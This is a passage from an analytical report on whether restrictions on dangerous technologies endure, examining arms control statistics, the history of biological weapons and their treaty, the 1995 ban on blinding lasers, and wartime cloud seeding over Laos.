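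Japan's restriction lasted for decades and through changes of ruler, but it does not meet the requirement in this report's definition of durable restraint that it hold through crises. If 200 years counts as lasting, the case refutes the no-restraint version of the inductive claim, that no restriction on a useful technology lasts. Someone who thinks a restriction must also survive a real need for the weapon can reasonably reject Japan as a counterexample.

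The modern rows also don't classify agreements by how long they lasted. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets for the rest of a war that ended three years later, and this counts as a success. The treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles each lasted about thirty years and count as collapses. Defining success as at least twenty-five years of compliance would reverse all three verdicts.

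The share of restrictions that appear to have held also depends on how old they are when counted. Suppose, for illustration, that every restriction has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year. Then 82 percent would still stand after ten years, 55 percent after thirty and 13 percent after a hundred. Restraint would look normal in a survey of young treaties and rare in a survey of old ones, even though the restrictions were equally fragile. The table mixes agreements from 1868 with one from 2008.

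### Why half is not the chance of escaping abuse

Each row in the table is an attempt at regulation, not a technology. Mainly for this reason, the middle rate doesn't show that the next dangerous technology has about an even chance of escaping abuse.

Scharre and Lamberth write that arms control is the exception, and that states mostly compete in weapons without any limits. If states tried to restrict 40 of 200 weapons and succeeded with 20, half of the attempts would have held, but only a tenth of the weapons would be under a working restriction. Counting only attempts can also make abuse look more common than it is. It leaves out vaccination, a powerful technology that people have hardly abused, because nobody has negotiated a treaty against its hostile use.

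States also tend to sign bans that require them to give up little. Four of the successes are bans on putting certain weapons in Antarctica, on the moon, in space and on the seabed. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that bans of this kind have worked only where the weapons would have had little military value. Yet the ban on arming Antarctica counts as much as the ban on gas. Without those four bans, the updated middle rate falls from 51 to 46 percent and the strict rate from 34 to 27 percent.

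The rows also aren't independent. Four of them cover chemical weapons. The 1899 ban on gas shells failed, the 1925 ban on gas and the 1993 ban on chemical weapons succeeded with limits, and an export agreement came between those two. Nuclear weapons account for even more rows. Later agreements often build on earlier ones, as the cluster munitions treaty did on the land mine treaty, so one success makes others more likely. The 41 rows are therefore weaker evidence than 41 independent cases would be.

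Even the record of failures is uneven. Historians can find the text of a failed treaty, but a tacit understanding that nobody kept looks the same as no understanding. It is therefore unsurprising that the table's three cases of restraint without an explicit agreement, on saw-backed bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, are all successes.

Finally, the table records compliance rather than harm, so a restriction can fail without anyone abusing the weapon, or succeed even though someone does. When the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed, states were free to build more battleships, but building a battleship does not in itself harm anyone. The 1925 ban on gas counts as a success, although Italy gassed Ethiopians ten years later. The count therefore doesn't test the weak version of the inductive claim, that every powerful technology is abused at least once, or the strong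 version, that every one is abused heavily and repeatedly.

The table does test the claim that no restriction on a useful technology lasts, and one good counterexample is enough to refute it. Expanding bullets are a better candidate than Antarctica. They flatten inside the body and make a worse wound, and police forces and private gun owners use them regularly, so they clearly work. Yet many armies have forsworn them since 1899, through two world wars. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that ordinary bullets also stop soldiers, so the armies gave up very little. But a defender who says this has given up the original claim for a narrower one, that states keep weapons which are decisive and have no substitute. The table doesn't refute the narrower claim.

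### What follows from six out of six

Meselson's list of six technologies, all of them exploited for war, is a much smaller sample, and there is a standard way to work out what a sample that small is worth. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined that the chance of some outcome is unknown and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to begin with. If the outcome then occurs in *s* cases out of *n*, the chance that it occurs in the next case is:

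(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula adds one extra case of each kind to the count, so that a short run of identical results doesn't produce certainty. With six out of six, it gives a 7/8 chance, or about 88 percent, that the next major technology is exploited for war.

| Cases counted | Outcome | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Meselson's six technologies | 6 of 6 exploited | 7/8 (88%) |
| The same six plus vaccination | 6 of 7 exploited | 7/9 (78%) |
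| The same six plus six unexploited technologies | 6 of 12 exploited | 7/14 (50%) |
| Twentieth-century wars, assuming there were 200 | 6 of 200 involved gas | 7/202 (3%) |

One counterexample lowers the figure by ten percentage points, and six lower it to 50 percent. The last line uses a different reference class. It takes the count of gas wars that Watts cites and estimates the chance that the next war will involve gas. Both 88 percent and 3 percent are calculated correctly, but the first kind of figure is for predicting whether anyone will ever misuse chemistry, and the second is for predicting how often.

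The 88 percent also covers only the next technology. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next *k* technologies are all exploited is 7/(7 + *k*), which is 7/17, or 41 percent, for the next ten. So even someone who accepts Meselson's list without objection should think it more likely than not that at least one of the next ten will not be exploited, which would make "always" false.

With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another common choice, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1, gives 93 percent for six out of six. For the updated arms control table, with 21 successes out of 41, both methods give 51 percent for the next attempt, if we pretend the rows are independent.

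Laplace's rule also assumes that nobody picked the cases because of how they turned out. If Meselson had listed only technologies that he already knew armies had exploited, he would have got six out of six whatever the true rate was, and the estimate would stay at its starting value of one half. His selection was probably not that one-sided, since metallurgy and electronics would be on almost anyone's list of major technologies. A sensible estimate from his list alone is therefore somewhere between 50 and 88 percent.

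## Biological weapons: renunciation, secret violation and rare use

The arms control table lists the Biological Weapons Convention as a success with exceptions. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, broke it on an enormous scale, yet hardly anyone has used biological weapons in war since 1945. This rarity counts as restraint only if someone was tempted to use them, so it matters how seriously governments took these weapons.

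### What the United States had built

Every major combatant in the Second World War had some kind of biological weapons programme, according to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The American programme began in 1942. By the end of the war its main centre, Camp (later Fort) Detrick in Maryland, had about 250 buildings and 3,400 staff, some of whom worked on defence. Meselson wrote in 2001 that a plant in Indiana could fill 500,000 anthrax bombs a month, but a year later he put the figure at 1 to 1.5 million. Winston Churchill ordered half a million anthrax bombs in March 1944 and called that only a first instalment.

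The programme continued into the Cold War. In the 1950s the United States developed anthrax bombs for possible use against Soviet cities. To estimate how many it would need, it secretly released non-infectious aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg, which together had roughly the same range of climate and terrain as the targets. A new plant in Arkansas produced biological weapons from 1954 to 1969. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Pentagon planned to use incapacitating germs if American troops invaded Cuba, and expected them to kill about 1 percent of the people who fell ill. In 1968 the military held a major series of animal trials at sea in the South Pacific.

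In the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), Meselson recalled that none of the armed services wanted germ weapons. The Air Force had trouble planning attacks with them, the Army worried about infecting its own soldiers and thought the weapons dishonourable, and the Navy wanted to keep its ships clean. Critics of the Cuban plan inside the Pentagon thought that defenders who were too ill to retreat would stay in their foxholes and keep shooting until they ran out of ammunition.

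In another interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson said he didn't think the military had ever formally adopted a biological weapon, but according to his own 2001 paper, it had adopted tularemia as a lethal agent. Either way, in 1969 the United States held about 100,000 munitions, some filled with germs and some with harmless substitutes, and eighty tons of fungi for destroying wheat and rice. It didn't need a larger stockpile because its factories could quickly produce more.

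The United States gave up biological weapons after spending nearly thirty years developing them, though it could easily have kept them. The best argument for giving them up was that, with its huge nuclear arsenal, it needed them less than almost any other country did.

### Why Nixon gave them up

Meselson first heard the case for germ weapons in 1963, when he toured Fort Detrick as a summer consultant at the US arms control agency. He asked his guide why the Army made anthrax there, and the guide said that biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson soon decided that this was a reason not to have them. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he said to Statecraft. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, and he thought the United States was safer if mass destruction stayed expensive.

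He later wrote papers on the subject for Henry Kissinger, a friend from Harvard who became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. Nixon ordered the first full review of the programme in more than fifteen years. Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, with the support of the Defense and State Departments.

The National Research Council gives three reasons for the decision:

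- Germs could threaten large populations as much as nuclear weapons could, and a reliable defence was unlikely.
- They could be much simpler and cheaper to make, so if they spread, many more countries could hold Americans hostage.
- The American programme was pioneering a technology that others could easily copy, and it was likely to inspire them to do so.

Meselson adds that the weapons were hard to invent, since Fort Detrick had needed thousands of people. Copying them would be much easier, so it mattered whether the United States developed them first.

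Suppose, for illustration, that having germ weapons adds 1 point to American security and that each hostile country that acquires them subtracts 5. The American programme then makes the United States less safe if its research raises one such country's chance of getting them by more than 20 percentage points, or the chances of ten such countries by more than 2 percentage points each.

If the main effect of the American programme was to help other countries learn how to threaten Americans, the United States gained by stopping even if the Soviet Union carried on. Nixon could therefore renounce the weapons unconditionally. Von Neumann, by contrast, had expected countries to gain by breaking a ban that their rivals obeyed.

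Disgust played a part too. Nixon said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", and Meselson thinks that widespread abhorrence of disease as a weapon reinforced the strategic case. But disgust does not seem to have been decisive, because Nixon did not give up nerve gas, which arouses a similar horror. He renounced only its first use, and the United States kept chemical weapons for retaliation until the 1993 convention. Meselson agreed that the country needed them as long as the Soviet Union had them.

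Revulsion had more influence on his decision about toxins, which are poisons that living things make. The November announcement had left their status unclear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. Kissinger's paper recommended banning toxins from living organisms but allowing the same substances if chemists made them. Nixon rejected this compromise in February 1970 and renounced all toxins.

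Meselson had written a paper arguing for this. Its section on the president's authority and credibility quoted a *Washington Post* editorial that asked how Nixon could renounce one horror only to embrace botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that only this section had mattered to the president. If so, Nixon was responding less to his own disgust than to how the compromise would look to people who were disgusted.

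Much of this account comes from Meselson, who had himself made the argument from self-interest and may overrate its influence. But the decision to keep chemical weapons is documented, and it also suggests that self-interest mattered more than disgust.

### A ban without inspectors

Nixon also supported a British proposal that became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It took effect in 1975 and was the first worldwide treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of germs in war. The new treaty's members promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins, except for peaceful work. They also gave up equipment for delivering them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The words "hostile purposes" also bar a government from using germs on its own citizens. The treaty covers toxins regardless of who or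 what makes them, so Kissinger's compromise would have broken it.

This General Purpose Criterion makes the treaty hard to check because it bans purposes, not substances. The fermentors in Indiana could make anthrax or antibiotics, so finding a fermentor proves little. Defensive research is even harder to judge. In 2001 three American reporters revealed that the United States had secretly rebuilt part of a Soviet germ bomblet, built a mock weapons plant and tried to recreate an unusual strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described. The stated purpose was defence, but Meselson thought it reasonable to ask which activities of this kind the treaty allows.

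The treaty has no inspectors. Meselson wrote in 2001 that it also had no organisation, budget or built-in penalties. Members have been supposed to exchange annual reports since 1987. The treaty had 186 members at the end of 2024, and they submitted just over 110 reports that year, according to the US State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025).

### The Soviet programme

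The Soviet Union joined the treaty and expanded its germ weapons programme. Its military had worked on such weapons since the 1920s. In 1972, the year governments signed the treaty, the Soviet Union added Biopreparat, a secret programme under civilian cover that ran until at least 1992. The National Research Council reports that more than 60,000 people worked on Soviet biological weapons by the early 1990s. The American wartime programme had about one-fifteenth as many at its peak.

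Former officials of the Soviet programme have said they believed the American renunciation was a hoax to hide a secret programme. They knew what the United States had built before 1969 and that it led the world in molecular biology. Ken Alibek, who ran a weapons plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and defected in 1992, wrote that he had found it easy to believe the West would attack in a moment of Soviet weakness.

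The hoax story is a convenient excuse. It can't explain why the Soviet programme began, since the programme was already decades old in 1969, but it may help explain why the programme grew. Nixon had really disarmed, but he gave Moscow no way to check, and neither did the treaty. Inspections might have exposed cheating and also reassured any government that was complying but suspected others.

The Soviet Union built the Stepnogorsk plant in the early 1980s to make anthrax bombs at short notice. It had ten 20,000-litre fermentors, underground stores and machines for filling bombs. The staff carried out dozens of test runs, but they never received the order to start full production, and the plant never built up a stockpile.

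Accounts conflict on what the rest of the programme produced. The National Research Council reports hundreds of tons of anthrax spores and tens of tons of other germs, including smallpox and plague. Alibek wrote that in the 1970s the military command ordered a twenty-ton stockpile of smallpox. In 1992, however, Russia declared that the Soviet Union had built large production plants but never created any stockpiles. Even if that is true, the weapons work broke the treaty. A Russian general said in 1998 that activities at the Soviet test site on an Aral Sea island had been in "direct violation" of it.

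The programme's worst known disaster was the accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 64 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered its closure.

### Who has used germs and toxins

Compared with these preparations, the record of known attacks is short.

| When | Who | Target | Known toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | German agents | Horses, mules, cattle and reindeer | Unknown number of animals |
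| 1937–45 | Japanese army | China, including some eleven cities | At least 700 dead from plague alone |
| 1984 | Religious cult in Oregon | Restaurant salad bars | About 750 ill, none dead |
| 1990s | Aum Shinrikyo | Tokyo | No discernible effect |
| 2001 | Sender of the anthrax letters | People in the United States | 22 ill, of whom 5 died |
| 2024 | Russia, according to five European governments | Alexei Navalny | 1 dead |

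The Japanese attacks were by far the worst. Unit 731, a secret army unit in Manchuria, attacked Chinese civilians with plague, anthrax and typhoid and killed people in experiments. The total death toll may be much higher than 700. After the war, American officials gave the unit's commander, Shiro Ishii, immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data.

The later attacks in the table killed six people in total, while the accident at Sverdlovsk killed more than ten times as many. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale, but it used the nerve agent sarin, not germs, in its deadly attacks of 1994 and 1995. This is some evidence that small groups find germs hard to use, though one cult's failure is a poor guide to what a more competent group could do.

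The table is probably incomplete, because an attack can look like a natural outbreak. In Oregon, investigators took a year to establish that the poisonings were deliberate, and they succeeded only because the cult's own leader called for an investigation. A few small attacks could easily have gone unnoticed, though a campaign like Japan's would be much harder to miss.

The last case in the table is disputed. In February 2026 Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. Epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, does not occur naturally in Russia. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of breaking both the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

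Russia rejected the accusation. It also argued that the chemical weapons inspectorate could not discuss epibatidine, because such toxins fall under the biological treaty, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). That position would benefit Russia, because the biological treaty has no inspectorate.

### Accusations and talks up to 2026

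The US State Department concluded in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea both have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and is renovating a military institute that once turned viruses into weapons.

The department is less definite about China and Iran. It says Chinese military institutions study toxins with possible weapons uses, and that Iran could use some of its medical research to produce lethal agents if its leaders asked for them. It does not find that either country has a weapons programme today.

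Outsiders can't check most of this, and a renovated institute might be doing defensive work. American accusations about biological weapons have also been wrong before. Alleged biological and other weapons were a primary reason for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but later searches found no stockpiles. In January 1984, however, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, and Yeltsin confirmed the violation eight years later. The findings on Russia therefore deserve to be taken seriously, but they are not proof.

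Inspections might settle some of these arguments. Treaty members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States pulled out. Meselson blames the American drug industry's association, which assumed that visits to factories would harm its members. The association had never asked Roy Vagelos of the drug company Merck, who told Meselson over lunch after the talks failed, "We would welcome verification!"

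In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again. By late August 2026 they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But on verification, they have nearly agreed only on which subjects another group should discuss. They have not agreed on a system of inspections, and they still differ over whether any future arrangement could be legally binding.

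Every member must accept the report, and Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questions whether the group has made enough progress to finish on time. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all members will consider the results in 2027.

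Meselson wants inspections, but only good ones, because a system that was easy to fool could convince governments that they could get away with cheating. He also thinks a treaty without inspections is better than none, for a reason he learned from a former Soviet negotiator. When officials meet to decide whether to start a weapons programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out, and a treaty makes that question harder to dismiss. The argument is sensible, but it evidently didn't stop the Soviet Union from running a secret weapons programme.

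### How the inductive claim fares

The weak version of the claim, that every powerful technology is abused at least once, is true of biological weapons, because Japan used them to attack Chinese cities.

The strong version, which requires heavy and repeated abuse, fits only one army in one war. Japan used germs repeatedly, and it may have killed far more people than the confirmed figures show. But in 2001 Meselson could find no later use of biological weapons in war, and the attacks since then have been tiny. Even the Soviet Union, which had prepared extensively, apparently never used them, although it fought for nearly ten years in Afghanistan against guerrillas who could not have replied in kind. The strong version would fit the record much better if building weapons counted as abuse, because both superpowers built them on an industrial scale.

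The American renunciation of germ weapons is a good counterexample to the claim that no restriction on a useful technology lasts. It has lasted 57 years, through nine later presidents, the end of the Cold War and an anthrax attack on Americans. The treaty is a much weaker counterexample, because it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing and testing germ weapons and may not be stopping Russia or North Korea now.

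The American renunciation is only limited evidence against the claim, because the United States had nuclear weapons and its armed services didn't want biological ones. It doesn't show that a state would give up a decisive weapon with no substitute. But it is hard to call biological weapons useless when the Soviet Union employed 60,000 people to work on them. The United States also kept to its decision after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated from the start. By Nixon's reasoning, this was still sensible, because a new American programme would have given other countries another one to copy.

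## Blinding lasers: a weapon banned before it was used in war

The United States made germ weapons for decades before giving them up, but it gave up blinding lasers when it had only prototypes and a contract for fifty more. In October 1995, governments agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently. This ban was preemptive, like the 1899 ban on gas shells. The gas ban collapsed in World War I, but the laser ban has lasted 31 years without a confirmed violation.

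### How a weak laser destroys an eye

A laser doesn't need much power to blind someone, because the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny point on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This makes the beam at least 100,000 times more intense, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). It happens with visible and near-infrared light, which passes straight through the front of the eye. The beam burns the retina or bursts its blood vessels, sometimes in less time than a blink, and doctors can't repair the damage. Binoculars make the injury worse because they collect more of the beam.

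*Blinded by the Light* (McCall 1997) explains that victims lose the centre of their vision, so they can no longer read, drive or aim a rifle. They are not usually left in total darkness.

Armies also use lasers for other purposes:

- A *rangefinder* measures the distance to a target, and a similar device, a designator, marks the target for a guided bomb. Either can blind people by accident. The manual for the American Abrams tank warned crews that its rangefinder was hazardous out to 8,000 metres.
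- A *dazzler* floods the eye with light so that a person can't see for a short time.
- A *high-energy laser* burns the target itself, such as a missile or a drone.

Dazzlers are the hardest to tell apart from blinding weapons, because one device can do both. The Chinese company Norinco advertised that its ZM-87 "laser disturber" could injure eyes two to three kilometres away and cause temporary flash blindness at ten. Whether it injured or only dazzled a soldier would therefore depend partly on distance. Dazzling someone in daylight takes so much light that two specialists quoted by McCall thought it almost impossible to do without permanent damage.

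### How close armies were to having them

American companies began developing laser weapons in the mid-1970s. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, many of them previously secret. At least five had produced prototypes: Stingray, Outrider, Dazer, Cobra and the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). The army sent Stingray and Dazer to the Gulf War in 1991 but didn't fire them as weapons.

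The LCMS was the closest to mass production. It weighed 42 pounds, was mounted on an M-16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optical equipment, but a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and passes through into the user's eyes. On 31 August 1995 the army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 working units and 25 low-power ones for training. It planned to buy about 2,500, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

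China was more open about its laser weapon, the ZM-87. Norinco showed it at arms fairs in 1995 and wrote in its sales leaflet that a major use was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Researchers in France, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Germany had reportedly worked on laser weapons too, though no country was thought to have put them into full production.

### The campaign and the Pentagon's reversal

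Sweden and Switzerland were the first to propose declaring the use of lasers against people illegal, at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives an insider's account of what followed.

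The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Officials who opposed a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so the Red Cross brought in doctors and psychiatrists to compare blindness with other war wounds. It published the results in a book that was too long to persuade busy ministers, so in 1994 it produced an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Doctors' associations, blind people's organisations and veterans' groups joined the campaign.

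Twenty-five countries had spoken in favour of a ban at the preparatory talks by January 1995, and only the United States opposed any ban. Its military lawyers argued that blinding enemy soldiers was legal. On 1 September, the day after the army signed the LCMS contract, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and supported negotiations to ban them. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had worded the policy to protect the LCMS, but the Pentagon cancelled the system five weeks after the announcement.

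Several things seem to have changed the Pentagon's mind. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the Pentagon began reviewing its policy after sending three experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995. The Human Rights Watch report then embarrassed the Pentagon, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Perry in July. Perry also found that few senior officers thought blinding useful or appropriate. One of his officials said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

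The Chinese brochure probably helped as well. American troops relied heavily on binoculars, rangefinders and night sights, and the Marine Corps warned that anyone pointing these at an enemy who had the right laser risked permanent blindness. When the Pentagon announced it had cancelled the LCMS, it said it hoped to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". Nixon had reasoned similarly that the United States would lose more from other countries having germ weapons than it would gain from having them itself.

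### What Protocol IV forbids

Governments adopted the ban in Vienna on 13 October 1995 as Protocol IV to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. It came into force on 30 July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). Members may not use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapons have other combat uses, and may not transfer them to anyone. When members use other lasers, they must take all feasible precautions against blinding people.

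The rule doesn't stop members from making and storing blinding lasers. Ten countries wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that members don't have to declare what they hold and that the Protocol sets no penalties. Dazzlers that aren't designed to blind permanently remain lawful, and the Protocol doesn't prohibit blinding someone as a side effect of a legitimate use of a laser.

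The ban also protects only "unenhanced" vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. A separate article allows incidental blinding when armies use lasers against optical equipment. Together, these clauses could be read as permission to blind a soldier who is looking through binoculars. Doswald-Beck rejects that reading, arguing that because the laser doesn't harm the binoculars, blinding the person behind them is its direct result and not incidental.

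In November 1995, Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, argued in a memo for an even looser reading, under which the Protocol prohibited only mass blinding and not the blinding of individuals. Parks had written in 1977 that the law usually gives way to effective weapons. Perry overruled him in May 1996.

The United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* lists 111 members, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine. China joined in 1998, but the United States did not join until January 2009. Iran, Egypt, Syria and both Koreas are not on the list.

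### Has anyone broken it?

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no member had violated the ban and no state had ever used a permanently blinding laser in war. Nobody seems to have confirmed such a use since. People have reported laser injuries and attacks both before and after the ban, but some of these reports are only allegations.

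| When | Reported incident | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Soviet troops aimed rangefinders at Chinese soldiers | Unconfirmed |
| 1982 | British ships dazzled Argentine pilots in the Falklands War | A minister reportedly admitted using dazzlers, but a ministry spokesman had denied there was evidence |
| 1980s | Iraq used Soviet-made rangefinders against Iranians' eyes | US military intelligence thought laser eye injuries "highly probable" |
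| 1989 | Soviet ships aimed lasers at American aircraft | Four reported incidents, one with an eye injury |
| 1991 | An American soldier saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in one eye | Doctors found signs of laser burns, but nobody established that the Iraqis meant to blind him |
| 2009 | American lasers injured American troops in Iraq | Reported accidents; one soldier lost the sight in one eye |
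| 2023 | A Chinese coast guard ship aimed a laser at a Philippine crew | The Philippines said it blinded them temporarily; China said it was measuring distance |
| 2025 | A Chinese warship aimed a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea | Germany's accusation, which China rejected |

The early reports, collected mostly by McCall and Human Rights Watch, give some reason to doubt that nobody had used such a weapon before the ban. Soldiers may well have deliberately blinded people with rangefinders in the 1980s. No one has shown that they used a weapon built to blind, which is what the Protocol forbids.

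Dazzlers are a more serious problem for the ban. Two days before the ban came into force, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) warned of an "explosion" of dazzler programmes that might be blinding weapons in disguise. American and British troops later used dazzlers in Iraq and Afghanistan. The 2009 accidents that Vice describes show how easily a dazzler can do permanent harm, but they aren't evidence of a violation, because the ban depends on what a weapon was designed to do, which outsiders can rarely check.

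High-energy lasers are now in service too. In December 2025 the Israeli military received its first Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts for shooting down rockets and drones. It is roughly 100 million times as powerful as a lecture pointer, and even the light it scatters could be dangerous to eyes. It is lawful because it is meant to burn aircraft and rockets, though the Protocol still requires precautions. Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" that states may build a laser to kill a soldier but not to blind him.

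Nobody is looking very hard for violations. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the parent treaty scheduled separate meetings in 2026 for its protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war, but none for the one on lasers. A secret stockpile would be easy to miss, and it would be legal. Widespread use would be much harder to hide, because the victims would survive and eye doctors would see the same burns repeatedly. The record is therefore good evidence that no army has blinded people on a large scale, but weak evidence that none has kept the means to do so.

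### Why it has held

Crootof attributes the ban's success mostly to its narrow scope and the available substitutes. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they kept rangefinders, designators and dazzlers. But the rules on bombing and submarines also let states keep the weapons, and both sets of rules collapsed. The laser ban probably fared better because a rangefinder can do its job without blinding anyone, whereas submarine crews had to give up their only advantage to obey the rules.

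The weapons' low military value matters at least as much. People in the American programmes described many problems to Human Rights Watch. The gunner couldn't tell whether the beam had hit, or by how much it had missed. To stop a sniper, the laser had to line up exactly with the sniper's sight. Long-range guided weapons did most of the same jobs better, and after two decades the army still had no tactics for using lasers. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to understate the weapons' usefulness. But Perry's officials said much the same before there was a ban to justify.

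Not everyone in the armed forces agreed. Army studies in the early 1980s had called lasers "highly effective force multipliers", and the Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat. That suggests the weapon had some use, but few people would fight to keep it.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, puts more weight on horror and the fear that the weapons would spread. It suggests that stigma may have restrained even countries outside the Protocol. Horror surely helped the campaign, and protecting human eyesight gave negotiators an obvious place to draw the line. But blindness was just as horrible in 1986, when states ignored the issue, so horror doesn't explain why they agreed nine years later. By 1995 the weapons were real and for sale. Experts at the Red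 Cross meetings had predicted that rich countries would be the only ones to have them for 20 or 30 years at most, and after the ZM-87 appeared, even that estimate looked too long.

The timing was also lucky. Most governments didn't believe in the weapon a few years earlier, and a few years later the American army might have had 2,500 of them, along with soldiers trained to use them and a manufacturer lobbying for more.

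### Did anyone resist a temptation?

The United States cancelled a weapon it had just paid for, and there were signs that Norinco had taken the ZM-87 off the market, so the restraint was real. But the temptation was small, since $400 million over two decades is about $20 million a year, a trivial sum for the Pentagon. Blinding lasers barely meet AI Impacts' standard, which requires that an actor pass up substantial value.

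Counted as a separate technology, blinding lasers are evidence against the weak version of the inductive claim, because there is no confirmed case of anyone using one to do serious harm. They are even clearer evidence against the strong version. But a 42-pound rifle attachment that no army fielded is hardly a powerful technology, so a defender of the claim can fairly ask to count lasers as a whole. Lasers are used to read barcodes and repair eyes, but they have also guided many bombs. If guiding a bomb counts as abuse, lasers as a whole satisfy the weak version and perhaps the strong one.

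The ban is stronger evidence against the claim that no restriction on a useful technology lasts. It has lasted through several changes of government in its main member states and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, without inspectors. The weapon was useful enough for an army to order it. But no member is known to have faced a battle in which it badly needed to stop people and could do so only by blinding them, so the ban hasn't been tested as the land mine treaty was after Russia invaded Ukraine.

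## Changing the environment as a weapon

In 1955 von Neumann thought that people would probably start intervening in the atmosphere and climate "in a few decades", and that they would exploit global climate control once they had it. He suggested that a thin layer of coloured matter spread over ice would melt it by making it absorb more sunlight, while dust high in the atmosphere would have a cooling effect. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed up for about three years, and he estimated that if it had stayed up for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit. He expected scientists to learn soon how to predict the effects of such interventions.

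Seventy-one years later, nobody can control a region's climate, let alone use it against an enemy. The first half of the forecast was wrong, or at least far too early. The second half remains untested, because it depends on the first. (The nearest thing to an artificial Krakatoa is geoengineering, which large countries have so far left alone, but it would cool the attacker along with the enemy.)

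Von Neumann's forecast about rainmaking was more accurate. He thought the evidence suggested it was attainable, and twelve years later the United States was using it in a war.

### Rainmaking over Laos

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of mostly primitive roads through Laos. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*, bombing had failed to stop the traffic by 1966, and Pentagon scientists proposed bogging it down in mud. Defence officials described the result to senators at a secret hearing in March 1974, later published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Weather Modification* (1974).

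The operation, usually known as Popeye, relied on the ability of water droplets in a cloud to stay liquid below freezing point. Crews dropped burning cartridges of silver iodide or lead iodide into the rising air inside a cloud. The particles made the droplets freeze, which released heat. The warmer air rose faster and drew in more moist air from below, so the cloud grew until it collapsed in a shower. The effect normally lasted about half an hour, and the method worked only on clouds already close to producing rain.

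The monsoon already made the roads almost impassable every summer, and cloud seeding was meant to extend the muddy season at both ends. In a test in October 1966, more than 85 percent of the seeded clouds reacted as the scientists had hoped. From 20 March 1967 to 5 July 1972, crews flew 2,602 missions and dropped 47,409 cartridges, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year.

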